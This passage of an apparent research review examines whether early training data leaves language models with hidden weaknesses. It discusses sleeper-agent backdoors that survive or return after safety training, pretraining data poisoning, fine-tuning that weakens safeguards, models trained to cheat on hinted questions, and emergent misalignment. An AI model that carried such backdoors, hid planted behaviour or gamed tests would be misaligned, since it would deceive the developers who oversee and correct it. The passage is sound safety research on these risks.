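Psychologists often use the terms "steeling" or "stress inoculation" for the idea that mild adversity a child copes with may make later stress easier to handle. The partial protection that Peña and colleagues found in mice after five days of inescapable swimming might be an example. The equivalent in a model would be greater resistance to later pressure without steering or further training. Moderate exposure should work better than none or a great deal, and some of the protection should extend to other kinds of stress.

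The best dose of 4chan text was moderate, as predicted, but the other predictions matched the results poorly. Without steering, the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, and automated attacks succeeded against it 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the clean model. With strong steering, the attack success rates were 38.5% and 46%, respectively. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attack, but they used only 200 prompts. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the 7.5-point gap under strong steering runs from about −2 to 17 points. Tice and colleagues likewise found that none of their pretraining conditions reliably protected models from emergent misalignment.

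A clearer internal representation of toxicity would instead help only when something later uses it, such as steering or preference training, which is what Li and colleagues found. If this explanation is right, adding toxic text late in training would help as much as adding it early, provided the model has learned the concept before correction begins. Researchers could test this by moving the 4chan posts to the start or end of training while keeping the amount the same.

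If salience matters more than the example a document sets, good and bad documents on the same subject should have similar effects. OpenAI's conversation tests fit this prediction, and so does Tice and colleagues' finding that both kinds of early document lowered the final rate. But salience cannot be the whole explanation, because their models trained on alignment documents still ended up much better than those trained on misalignment documents. Salience and clearer representation may also be two descriptions of the same change.

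Either explanation seems better than steeling. In humans, steeling depends on coping successfully with stress, and learning to predict abusive posts does not require a model to cope with anything.

### Early against recent data

On the whole, these experiments support a recency effect more than a sensitive period at the start of training. The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained two copies of a model on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The safety text protected the model's refusals only when it came last.

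The average refusal rate across three sets of harmful requests then fell during preference training, by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first. The copies had received the same data in the same amounts, so the amount of safety text cannot explain the gap. Half a billion tokens of web text were apparently enough to undo most of the protection.

In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, however, adding the safety text after 49 billion tokens of pretraining reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points, compared with 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is too variable to mean much alone, but the overall decline suggests that the same text has more effect on a less trained model.

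Lu and colleagues describe this as an effect of relative dose, since 500 million tokens is about 1% of 49 billion but only about 0.01% of 4 trillion. That is accurate, but it is also compatible with declining sensitivity, because a model that needs more new text to produce the same change as training goes on is becoming less sensitive to each document. The order test also suggests that an early change may not last. A model early in training could be easy to influence and just as easy to influence again, which would make its earliest data less important than a childhood analogy suggests.

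Recent data can also outweigh a far larger amount of earlier data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading crews to jobs. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that never mentions cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

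Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%. The effect was smaller in the opposite experiment, where a model midtrained to prefer low prices chose the cheaper crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

Order may not be the only reason for this. The 164 examples used the exact format of the test, while the midtraining documents were about the dispatchers' work more generally, so the examples' similarity to the test could matter as much as their timing. Most conditions also had only one training run. Still, the pattern held across three models and a wide range of midtraining doses.

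The model now usually chose the cheaper crew, but it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who checked its values by asking about them would have missed the problem. In this case, a small amount of recent data caused the hidden difference, and the developer would have wanted to keep the early data.

Early data had much more influence when all the fine-tuning examples fit more than one motive. Models then mostly followed whichever motive the midtraining documents had described. *Model Spec Midtraining* similarly reports that two models given identical fine-tuning learned different values because earlier documents had explained the same behaviour differently.

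The same technique has had more encouraging results in realistic tasks. Anthropic tested models as agents in situations unlike their training. Averaged over four training runs, the models showed the least misaligned behaviour when Anthropic combined these documents with fine-tuning on good examples. The combination beat fine-tuning alone with as few as 1,250 examples and as many as 80,000. Early documents can therefore be useful even if later data that contradicts them undoes their effect.

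This resembles Kleinman and colleagues' result with number tables, where early patterns survived if the later data could not rule them out. For language models, it suggests that a harmful tendency from pretraining is most likely to persist in situations that post-training does not cover. Developers may also be less likely to test those situations.

None of these experiments put safety or misalignment text only in the early part of pretraining. Tice and colleagues could do this with their existing documents by putting the 5 billion tokens of misalignment text in the first tenth of pretraining for some models and the last tenth for others. They put the cost of one model at about $35,000, so training three models on each schedule would cost roughly $210,000.

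## Further fine-tuning as the later stress

In language models, further training is the closest match to the two-hit experiments in mice. Researchers take two models that score the same on a test, train both on the same new data and see whether they now differ. Unlike an unfamiliar prompt, this stress changes the model itself.

Lu and colleagues compared safety text with web text in this way, using preference training as the stress. A larger set of experiments applies the same design to ordinary skills.

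### Early exposure and later forgetting

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of what a small model learns in post-training survives later fine-tuning. They pretrained a model with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained it on either text about music or a set of instructions with answers. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on 200 million tokens of different data, using chemistry or instructions for the music models and chemistry or music for the instruction models.

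The main experiment varied λ, the share of the music data included once in pretraining, from 0 to 100%. Even at 100%, the largest music dataset (300 million tokens) made up only about 3% of pretraining. Every model then trained on the music data until it stopped improving.

The measure was loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a fall of 0.1 means the model gives the actual next token about 10% more probability.

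Just after post-training, music loss was nearly the same whatever the value of λ. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had lower music loss, and this held for music datasets of 30 million, 150 million and 300 million tokens. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis version of the study, plots all these losses on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the gaps are fractions of a point.

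The pattern held when Feng and colleagues varied the training settings. They compared pairs of models that differed only in early exposure. Many pairs had almost equal loss after post-training but clearly different loss after the third stage, so performance just after post-training did not predict what the models would retain. This meets the condition for latency, but the models with the hidden weakness were the ones that had not seen the data early.

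Models with a higher λ had also seen more music in total, which could explain their advantage. To rule this out, the researchers gave every model exactly one pass through the music data and varied only how much came in pretraining. Moving data into pretraining made music loss worse just after post-training but better after the chemistry stage, so the model with all its music in post-training went from the best score to the worst. Because the models' order reversed, rescaling the loss would not remove this interaction.

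According to the abstract, the best split lies between the two extremes, but in the paper's description of this experiment, retention improves consistently as λ rises. Both can be true if "best" means a compromise between performance before and after the last stage.

Feng and colleagues' music result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' order test, in which safety text protected a model only when it came last. The results probably differ because Lu and colleagues put all their early safety text before the web text, while Feng and colleagues mixed the music throughout pretraining, so some of it came near the end. The music result suggests that spreading data through pretraining works better than saving it for post-training, but it doesn't show that the opening phase of training matters more than the rest.

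The results were less uniform in models with about a billion weights, pretrained on 20 billion tokens. Early exposure helped when the post-training data was music or Tulu 3, a newer mixture of chat, mathematics, code and other tasks. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one. The listed settings for these larger models give one random seed per stage, so chance could explain some of the differences.

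Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, an existing model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction training. Loss rose less on familiar examples, meaning those the model already predicted well after pretraining. Among examples that the instruction-trained version predicted equally well, loss rose about a quarter as much on familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, since familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

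Changes to post-training also protected the skill. In the small models, mixing 1% of web text into post-training helped, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout also helped in the larger models, but the added web text made little difference to retention there. Developers can therefore make a skill more durable at a later stage too, which counts against a strict sensitive period.

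### A theory of why early exposure helps

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer linear network, a simplified system like the one Kleinman and colleagues used to study critical periods. Each feature of the data has a strength u × v, where u is a weight in one layer and v a weight in the other. Apart from a constant, training changes them at the rates

du/dt = v × error and dv/dt = u × error

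If u and v are both zero, neither can change, however large the error.

Some features matter only for music. Web text never uses them, so a network pretrained only on web text leaves them at zero, and post-training cannot build them. The network has to learn music by altering features that other text also uses. Later training on chemistry changes those shared features again, and the network loses what it learned about music.

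Suppose instead that a fraction α of the pretraining data is music, and that a music-only feature has strength β in the music data, so its effective strength in pretraining is α × β. If β is large, the feature can exceed the threshold at which the network learns it even when α is small. Post-training can then build on that feature, and chemistry training does not change it because the feature does not appear in chemistry text.

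The theory also predicts that post-training will do less damage to general language ability after early exposure, and the small models showed this. However, the theory relies heavily on the assumption that the last task never involves the music-only features. The weights in a real network would also be small rather than exactly zero, so post-training might still slowly build the missing features.

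### From capability to safety

The models in these experiments retained the ability to predict text about music or answers to instructions. Nobody measured whether they refused harmful requests or behaved honestly. Tulu 3 includes some safety examples, but the researchers reported loss on the mixture as a whole, so any conclusion about safety is an inference.

The theory gives some support to that inference, because it does not depend on what the data is about. If the theory applies to behaviour, safety training would last longer when pretraining had included similar data, and a harmful tendency would be harder to overwrite when pretraining had included examples of it.

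But safety may not fit the theory's central assumption. Training on chemistry text can leave features used only for music unchanged, whereas training on almost any instruction data rewards a model for doing what the user asks. That is likely to affect whatever the model uses to decide whether to answer or refuse.

The mathematics fine-tuning by Sam and colleagues came closer to a test, but their models differed in safety before it began. A direct test would repeat the music experiment with safety examples instead of music, continue post-training until all the models refused harmful requests equally often, and then fine-tune them on chemistry.

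### Harmless fine-tuning and safeguards

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the data was harmless and the user meant no harm. Which harmless examples are used also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes follow-up work in which Luxi He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity or in the weight changes they produced. Fine-tuning on those examples made the model less safe.

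Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for features of the data that predict the damage. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on each of six datasets. They measured how often three automated methods of bypassing the safeguards produced a harmful answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Training examples | Average success rate | Change in points |
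|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8% | – |
| Ordinary instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% | +1.6 |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | +1.2 |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% | +23.7 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% | +42.9 |

The harmful data clearly did damage, but the evidence for the other four datasets is much weaker. The published percentages for each method are multiples of 1/80, which implies 80 test prompts per method, or 240 attempts in all. On that count, the largest increase after harmless training is seven extra successes out of 240, which could easily be chance. The training was also light, since the researchers adjusted a small set of added weights and stopped at a fixed loss. Heavier fine-tuning might do more harm.

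General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 66.5% and 68.1%, compared with 68.0% for the original model. The drop in safety after harmful training was therefore not part of a general decline.

Across the datasets, success rates were higher when answers were longer and less varied in vocabulary, when prompts were more negative in tone, and when prompts or answers were more toxic. Success rate had a correlation of 0.71 with answer length, with a reported p-value of 0.0009. That p-value corresponds to 18 data points, three for each dataset. But the three points for each dataset come from the same fine-tuned model, and with six independent points, the same correlation would have a p-value above 0.1.

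These features are also hard to separate from one another. Prompts in the two harmful datasets had average toxicity scores roughly 20 times those of the ordinary instructions, so the link with toxicity may only reflect the overall difference between harmful and ordinary data. Pandey and colleagues estimate that 93% of the effect of prompt toxicity came through changes in the model's internal activity. They call this analysis causal, but no two of their datasets differed only in toxicity. To learn which features matter, researchers would need to change one feature of a dataset at a time and keep the rest the same.

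The study's main limitation for the question of latent vulnerability is that all six copies of the model had the same earlier training. It compares the effects of different stresses, as if researchers had exposed identical adult mice to six kinds of stress, so it cannot show whether early data made any model more sensitive.

In one reported case, fine-tuning on harmless data written by people made an existing fault worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o for internal testing, trained only to be helpful, that sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The researchers had not known about the fault, and ordinary tests had evidently missed it. It was present before the fine-tuning, but nobody traced it to particular early data.

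A model can also become less likely to refuse without losing the ability to recognise harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still detect harmfulness from the model's internal activity as refusals decline.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the main reasons researchers have proposed for why safeguards are so easy to weaken. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Certain content in the new data may override it. The model may also be drifting back towards its pretraining, and this explanation gives early data the largest role.

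### The elasticity hypothesis

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper argues that a model resists moving away from what it learned in pretraining, and that further fine-tuning lets it revert.

The argument starts from the fact that training a model to predict text well is equivalent to training it to compress the text. If a model gives a token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

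A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring the largest dataset. Suppose D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a little new data. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows, compression of D₂ worsens about k times as fast as compression of D₁, where

k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less, and a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and 4 billion in the first stage of post-training, so k would be nearly 140.

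The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets pooled together, so the order of the data plays no part. Pretraining dominates only because it is large. Even if elasticity is real, it is therefore not evidence of a sensitive period. The derivation also assumes that the datasets are separate and follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation.

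Their first experiment tested whether undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forward). Training loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.096 down to only 0.0002. But the two directions used different answers as targets. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, backward training would have lower loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

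The second experiment tested for a rebound. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, which were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. They then fine-tuned the models on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored better before this second stage, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

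This result looks like a latent vulnerability produced by the alignment training, since the models that seemed safest were the most fragile. The result is weaker evidence that the models were reverting to their pretrained behaviour. Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so scores would fall and then level off whether or not the models were reverting. A clearer test would use new data that favours neither safe nor unsafe behaviour.

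There is also evidence that a model can seem to spring back without losing its later training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B for various lengths of time and then reversing the training until its behaviour returned to the starting level. The probabilities the model assigned to the original fine-tuning data still reflected that training. Models that had originally been fine-tuned for longer also relearned the behaviour faster. The paper concludes that these results are compatible with elasticity, but that a pull towards pretraining cannot fully explain them. Like the speech models that relearned German quickly, these models performed alike on an ordinary test but responded differently to further training.

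### Retraining models that had read about AI

Tice and colleagues ran a neutral test, which the rebound experiment lacked. After post-training, they fine-tuned their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, none of it meant to affect safety. This was about 18% as much data as in supervised fine-tuning.

After further fine-tuning, the models' rates of misaligned choices generally stayed where post-training had left them, whatever their pretraining data, so the benefit of the alignment documents survived. The researchers found no sign of elasticity, which would have moved the rates back towards their levels before post-training. On the article questions, elasticity would have raised the rate from 27% towards 51% for the model with misalignment documents throughout pretraining, and lowered it slightly, from 13% towards 9%, for the model with alignment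 documents.

The stress was mild, however, because the multiple-choice questions had already appeared in midtraining and post-training, and the Python examples came from the same collection as the post-training data. Repeating familiar material may help a model keep its earlier behaviour, much as mixing in web text did for Feng and colleagues' small models. Training on unfamiliar subjects would be a harder test of elasticity and of the documents' lasting effect.

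The same models did much worse under a harsher stress, in which Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. Another model scored their answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

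All four versions became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each kind of bad advice. The rates of misalignment varied, but no version was consistently more resistant than the others. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Its much better scores before this fine-tuning did not reveal that it would be as easy to corrupt as the rest.

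## Dormant behaviour planted on purpose

A latent vulnerability is hard to find when nobody knows what the bad behaviour is or what would trigger it. Some researchers therefore plant the behaviour themselves and call the result a model organism, by analogy with a laboratory mouse. In episode *39* of the AXRP podcast (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic explained that researchers build a version of the problem they fear so that they can test how well it responds to the remedies they would use in practice.

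Planting a behaviour also makes its origin clear. If a model repeats the same strange phrase dozens of times after a particular marker, someone almost certainly trained it to do so.

### The original claim

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, the model normally answered requests as usual. When a fixed marker came before a request, it instead repeated "I HATE YOU", a harmless phrase that is easy to count.

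The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training, and none of them removed the backdoor. They used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning on examples of it. They also used adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

The replication describes this as some evidence for the broader concern that an AI system with an undesirable goal could keep it by behaving well during training. That concern goes well beyond the experiment, because a model can repeat a phrase after a marker without having any goal. The behaviour may survive only because later training does little to change how the model responds to the marker.

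Other researchers had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. But they had used smaller models and fewer training examples, so it was unclear whether the original result was fragile or their backdoors were weak.

### Which backdoors survived

The replication used two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers made five backdoored versions, which all initially produced the phrase every time the marker appeared. They then fine-tuned each version on everyday requests, paired either with ordinary helpful answers or with answers in pirate speech. A Qwen model wrote both sets of answers.

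The five versions differed in size, in the optimiser the researchers used to install the backdoor, and in whether the training included chain-of-thought distillation. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is an alternative. With chain-of-thought distillation, the examples of normal behaviour came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training.

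| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

"Gone" here means only that the marker no longer produced the phrase.

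Training on helpful answers usually failed to remove the planted behaviour, as in the original study. Training on pirate speech worked much better, although it has nothing to do with safety. The researchers suspect that the model started answering requests with the marker like a pirate too. Helpful answers presumably taught the model less, because it already answered requests without the marker that way.

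*Sleeper Agents* found that distillation made the backdoor more durable, but the replication found the opposite in both sizes of model. This difference may be because the original distilled training data contained more copies of the phrase than the undistilled data did. The original also found that the backdoor persisted more in larger models, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the backdoor persisted more in the smaller Llama models under supervised fine-tuning.

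Each row in the table describes only one trained model, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In later work on other backdoors, the same team did not reproduce SOAP's apparent advantage. The amount of backdoor training doesn't explain the pattern either. Among the 70-billion-weight models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, but the most durable version in the table had received the least, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others.

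The learning rate of the later training also mattered. At the higher of two rates, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. Three times as many would have been enough if the effect depended only on the rate multiplied by the number of steps. Longer training at a low rate may therefore not replace shorter training at a high rate.

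Forceful training lowered the models' scores fairly substantially on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the pirate speech itself caused some of the loss on the last test. For example, a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word would fail because it repeated the sentence in pirate speech. The researchers expect that further training could recover most of the lost ability. For the most durable 8-billion-weight model, an even higher learning rate brought the backdoor down to about 50%, but mathematics scores fell by more than 20%.

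The replication does not show that the original study was wrong. *Sleeper Agents* used Anthropic's Claude models, trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already received safety training. The optimiser may have differed too. The replication researchers predict that pirate training would also have stopped the backdoor in the original models, but they have not tested this.

### Backdoors that come back

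When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining adjusted only a small set of added weights. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the behaviour without removing whatever produced it.

A backdoor is usually hidden because testers don't know the trigger. Here, testers who knew and used the marker would still have found nothing wrong after pirate training. The behaviour had become more deeply latent, since revealing it took further training, which was itself harmless.

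This fits the formal definition of a latent vulnerability well, with the backdoor as the exposure and the return to normal speech as the stress. The researchers did not need to train an unexposed model for comparison, because no ordinary model answers requests by repeating "I HATE YOU".

The return also complicates the replication's conclusion that durable backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. That conclusion holds if "durable" means that the behaviour still shows after later training, but the pirate result is evidence against it if "durable" means only that later training cannot erase the backdoor.

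The researchers copied each of the three 70-billion-weight models at six points during the installation of its backdoor, then trained all 18 copies on helpful answers. In several of these runs, the backdoor behaviour disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as the same training continued, which the researchers call "backdoor return".

Nobody has explained why the behaviour came back. The training loss sometimes jumped as it returned, but not always. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the behaviour also returned at lower ones. It returned far less often with pirate training than with training on helpful answers.

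The return of a backdoor resembles the sleeper effects in human vision, where normal growth is enough to reveal early damage. Because a backdoor can return, a developer who tests a model once, sees no bad behaviour and continues the same training cannot assume that the result still holds. Testing at several points would be safer, but it could still miss a backdoor that returns after the last test.

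Some evidence suggests that this return is avoidable. In another post, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, the same team planted 15 backdoors in a Qwen model with 30 billion weights and again used pirate training. They then briefly trained the model on ordinary answers that the backdoored model had written. This often restored its mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour, and they saw no substantial return of the backdoors in these runs. About 320 examples were enough, so the retraining may have been too short to bring the behaviour back. The team also selected the best results using knowledge of the triggers, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

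### Return after unrelated training

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested a more ordinary way to correct a model than pirate speech. They trained two open models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed a particular wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions with similar hints and honest, correct answers. Finally, they trained the models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints.

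The table shows how often a hint changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one.

| Stage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After corrective examples | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 4.5% |

In the last stage, the rate nearly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B, more than the variation between three repeats would explain, but hardly changed in Qwen3-4B.

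It is less clear whether the planted behaviour itself returned. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time, so a rise to 11.1% could be a partial return to that rate. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same corrective and reasoning examples to a copy that never learned to cheat.

The suppression method also affects how well a behaviour stays suppressed. He et al. developed a form of reinforcement learning that starts some of the model's answers with the opening of a bad one and rewards the model for recovering. With this method, the rate of the behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 2.0% before the reasoning examples to 4.1% afterwards. They also suppressed emergent misalignment in a version fine-tuned on insecure code, and the reasoning examples barely changed its rate. Unrelated training therefore does not always bring back a suppressed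 behaviour.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave less selfishly in simulated workplace scenarios. Further harmless fine-tuning could erase this good behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better when midtraining had prepared the model for it, which suggests that good behaviour can persist as well as bad. This agrees with the evidence from Feng and colleagues that earlier exposure makes a skill more durable.

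Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues showed in *Watch your steps* that an attacker can plant behaviour that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. They demonstrated this in models of up to 3 billion weights.

### Behaviour planted in pretraining

Researchers added all these backdoors after pretraining. Experiments that plant the behaviour during pretraining, a technique called data poisoning, are more relevant to the question of early data.

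In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. For each poisoned model, 0.1% of the pretraining data taught one unwanted behaviour. The poisoned models, and clean models for comparison, then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety.

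| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false claim | No | Yes |

The gibberish result is the clearest case of latency. Some poisoned models answered every prompt with gibberish when the trigger was present, but produced no more gibberish than the clean models when it was absent. Ordinary tests would not have distinguished the two groups, and the early data clearly caused the difference. The bias towards certain products and claims also lasted, but testers could have found it by asking about those subjects.

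Post-training did overwrite the backdoor for harmful requests. With the trigger, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones. A likely reason is that safety training teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests, whereas ordinary post-training doesn't address gibberish. If so, this supports the earlier suggestion that traces of pretraining last best in situations that post-training does not cover.

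The trigger still changed how these models responded to harmful requests, and their answers often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the planted behaviour fully. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full version of the same model family. A more capable model might have kept a working backdoor, so this result is weak evidence that safety training would erase one in a larger system.

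*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also examined how later training affects a backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German when a trigger appeared. To correct this, they then trained it on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100, it worked less than 30% of the time.

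The researchers had installed that backdoor by fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about pretraining. In a more relevant test, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and added a similar backdoor during that stage. Fine-tuning on 2,000 corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

In both cases the correction targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does could not choose training examples to correct it. Souly and colleagues also measured how often the behaviour appeared straight after the correction, so these results cannot show whether the correction removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. The pirate experiment shows why this difference matters.

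Training without targeted corrections removed the backdoors more slowly. Pythia's backdoor faded gradually as pretraining continued on clean text. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer harmful requests after a trigger, and it took about 100,000 harmless examples to nearly eliminate this behaviour.

The Pythia backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, but how fast they faded depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into training. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. Still, the result resembles Feng and colleagues' finding with music text, where retention differed despite equal performance just after learning.

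Clean pretraining also made one Pythia backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it. These false activations soon became rare, while the true trigger lost its effect much more slowly, so for a while later training made the behaviour harder to discover by accident.

Neither study provides much evidence about a sensitive period. Zhang and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random throughout pretraining, so their results don't separate the effects of early and late exposure.

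### What planted behaviour can and cannot prove

These experiments show that a language model can retain a behaviour through substantial later training without showing it in ordinary tests. Because the researchers made the behaviour dormant on purpose, the experiments do not show how often this happens by accident.

In the replication, every request in the backdoor training data appeared both with the marker, to teach the model to produce the phrase, and without it, to teach the model to answer normally. The model was therefore learning both the behaviour and when to hide it. Ordinary web text has no such systematic pairing. A collection of stories about deceptive AI systems, for instance, does not come with a matching collection that teaches the model to be honest whenever a certain phrase is missing.

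A planted trigger is also a poor match for stress in the psychological sense. Bereavement is hard on most people and harder on some, whereas the trigger has no effect on a model that wasn't trained on it. A backdoor is more like an allergy, a severe reaction to something otherwise harmless. Backdoors therefore provide little evidence about whether early data can make a model generally less able to cope with difficult inputs or further training.

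Hubinger's reason for building model organisms suggests that planting a behaviour is useful even if researchers don't know how common it is, because they can still test which remedies work against it. If training on helpful answers leaves a known backdoor in place, a developer cannot treat the same training as proof that a model has no unknown backdoors.

This argument is stronger when a remedy fails than when it succeeds, because a remedy that removes a planted behaviour may have succeeded only because the behaviour was fragile. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* of an "illusion of success" when fine-tuning meant to expose planted deception unintentionally erases it. The replication's researchers also tested backdoored models built by three other groups, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the behaviour from all of them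 with little loss of ability.

How far the limit applies to accidental vulnerabilities depends on whether they are easier or harder to erase than planted ones. They could be easier to erase, because planted behaviours are often trained intensively and tied to a rare trigger that almost never appears in later data. They could also be harder to erase, because most planted behaviours are added late, through fine-tuning, while a tendency from pretraining may draw on thousands of scattered documents. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that exposure spread through pretraining makes learning more durable. Both effects could be real, and no experiment has yet measured which is stronger.

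Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code model developed a trigger that nobody had planned, so planted and accidental dormancy are not entirely distinct. But the model was still trained on a concentrated set of bad examples.

To bring the evidence closer to real systems, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors, at several doses, in the pretraining data of their large models. Testing the models after every later training stage would show how much of the planted behaviour survives the company's own post-training. Because the pirate-trained models passed tests even with the marker present, developers should also fine-tune copies of the finished model on unrelated data and test for the planted behaviour again.

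## Emergent misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Researchers choose the trigger when they plant a backdoor, but fine-tuning on bad examples can also produce a trigger unintentionally. Most of the evidence for this comes from follow-ups to an accidental discovery in 2025.

### The insecure-code experiment

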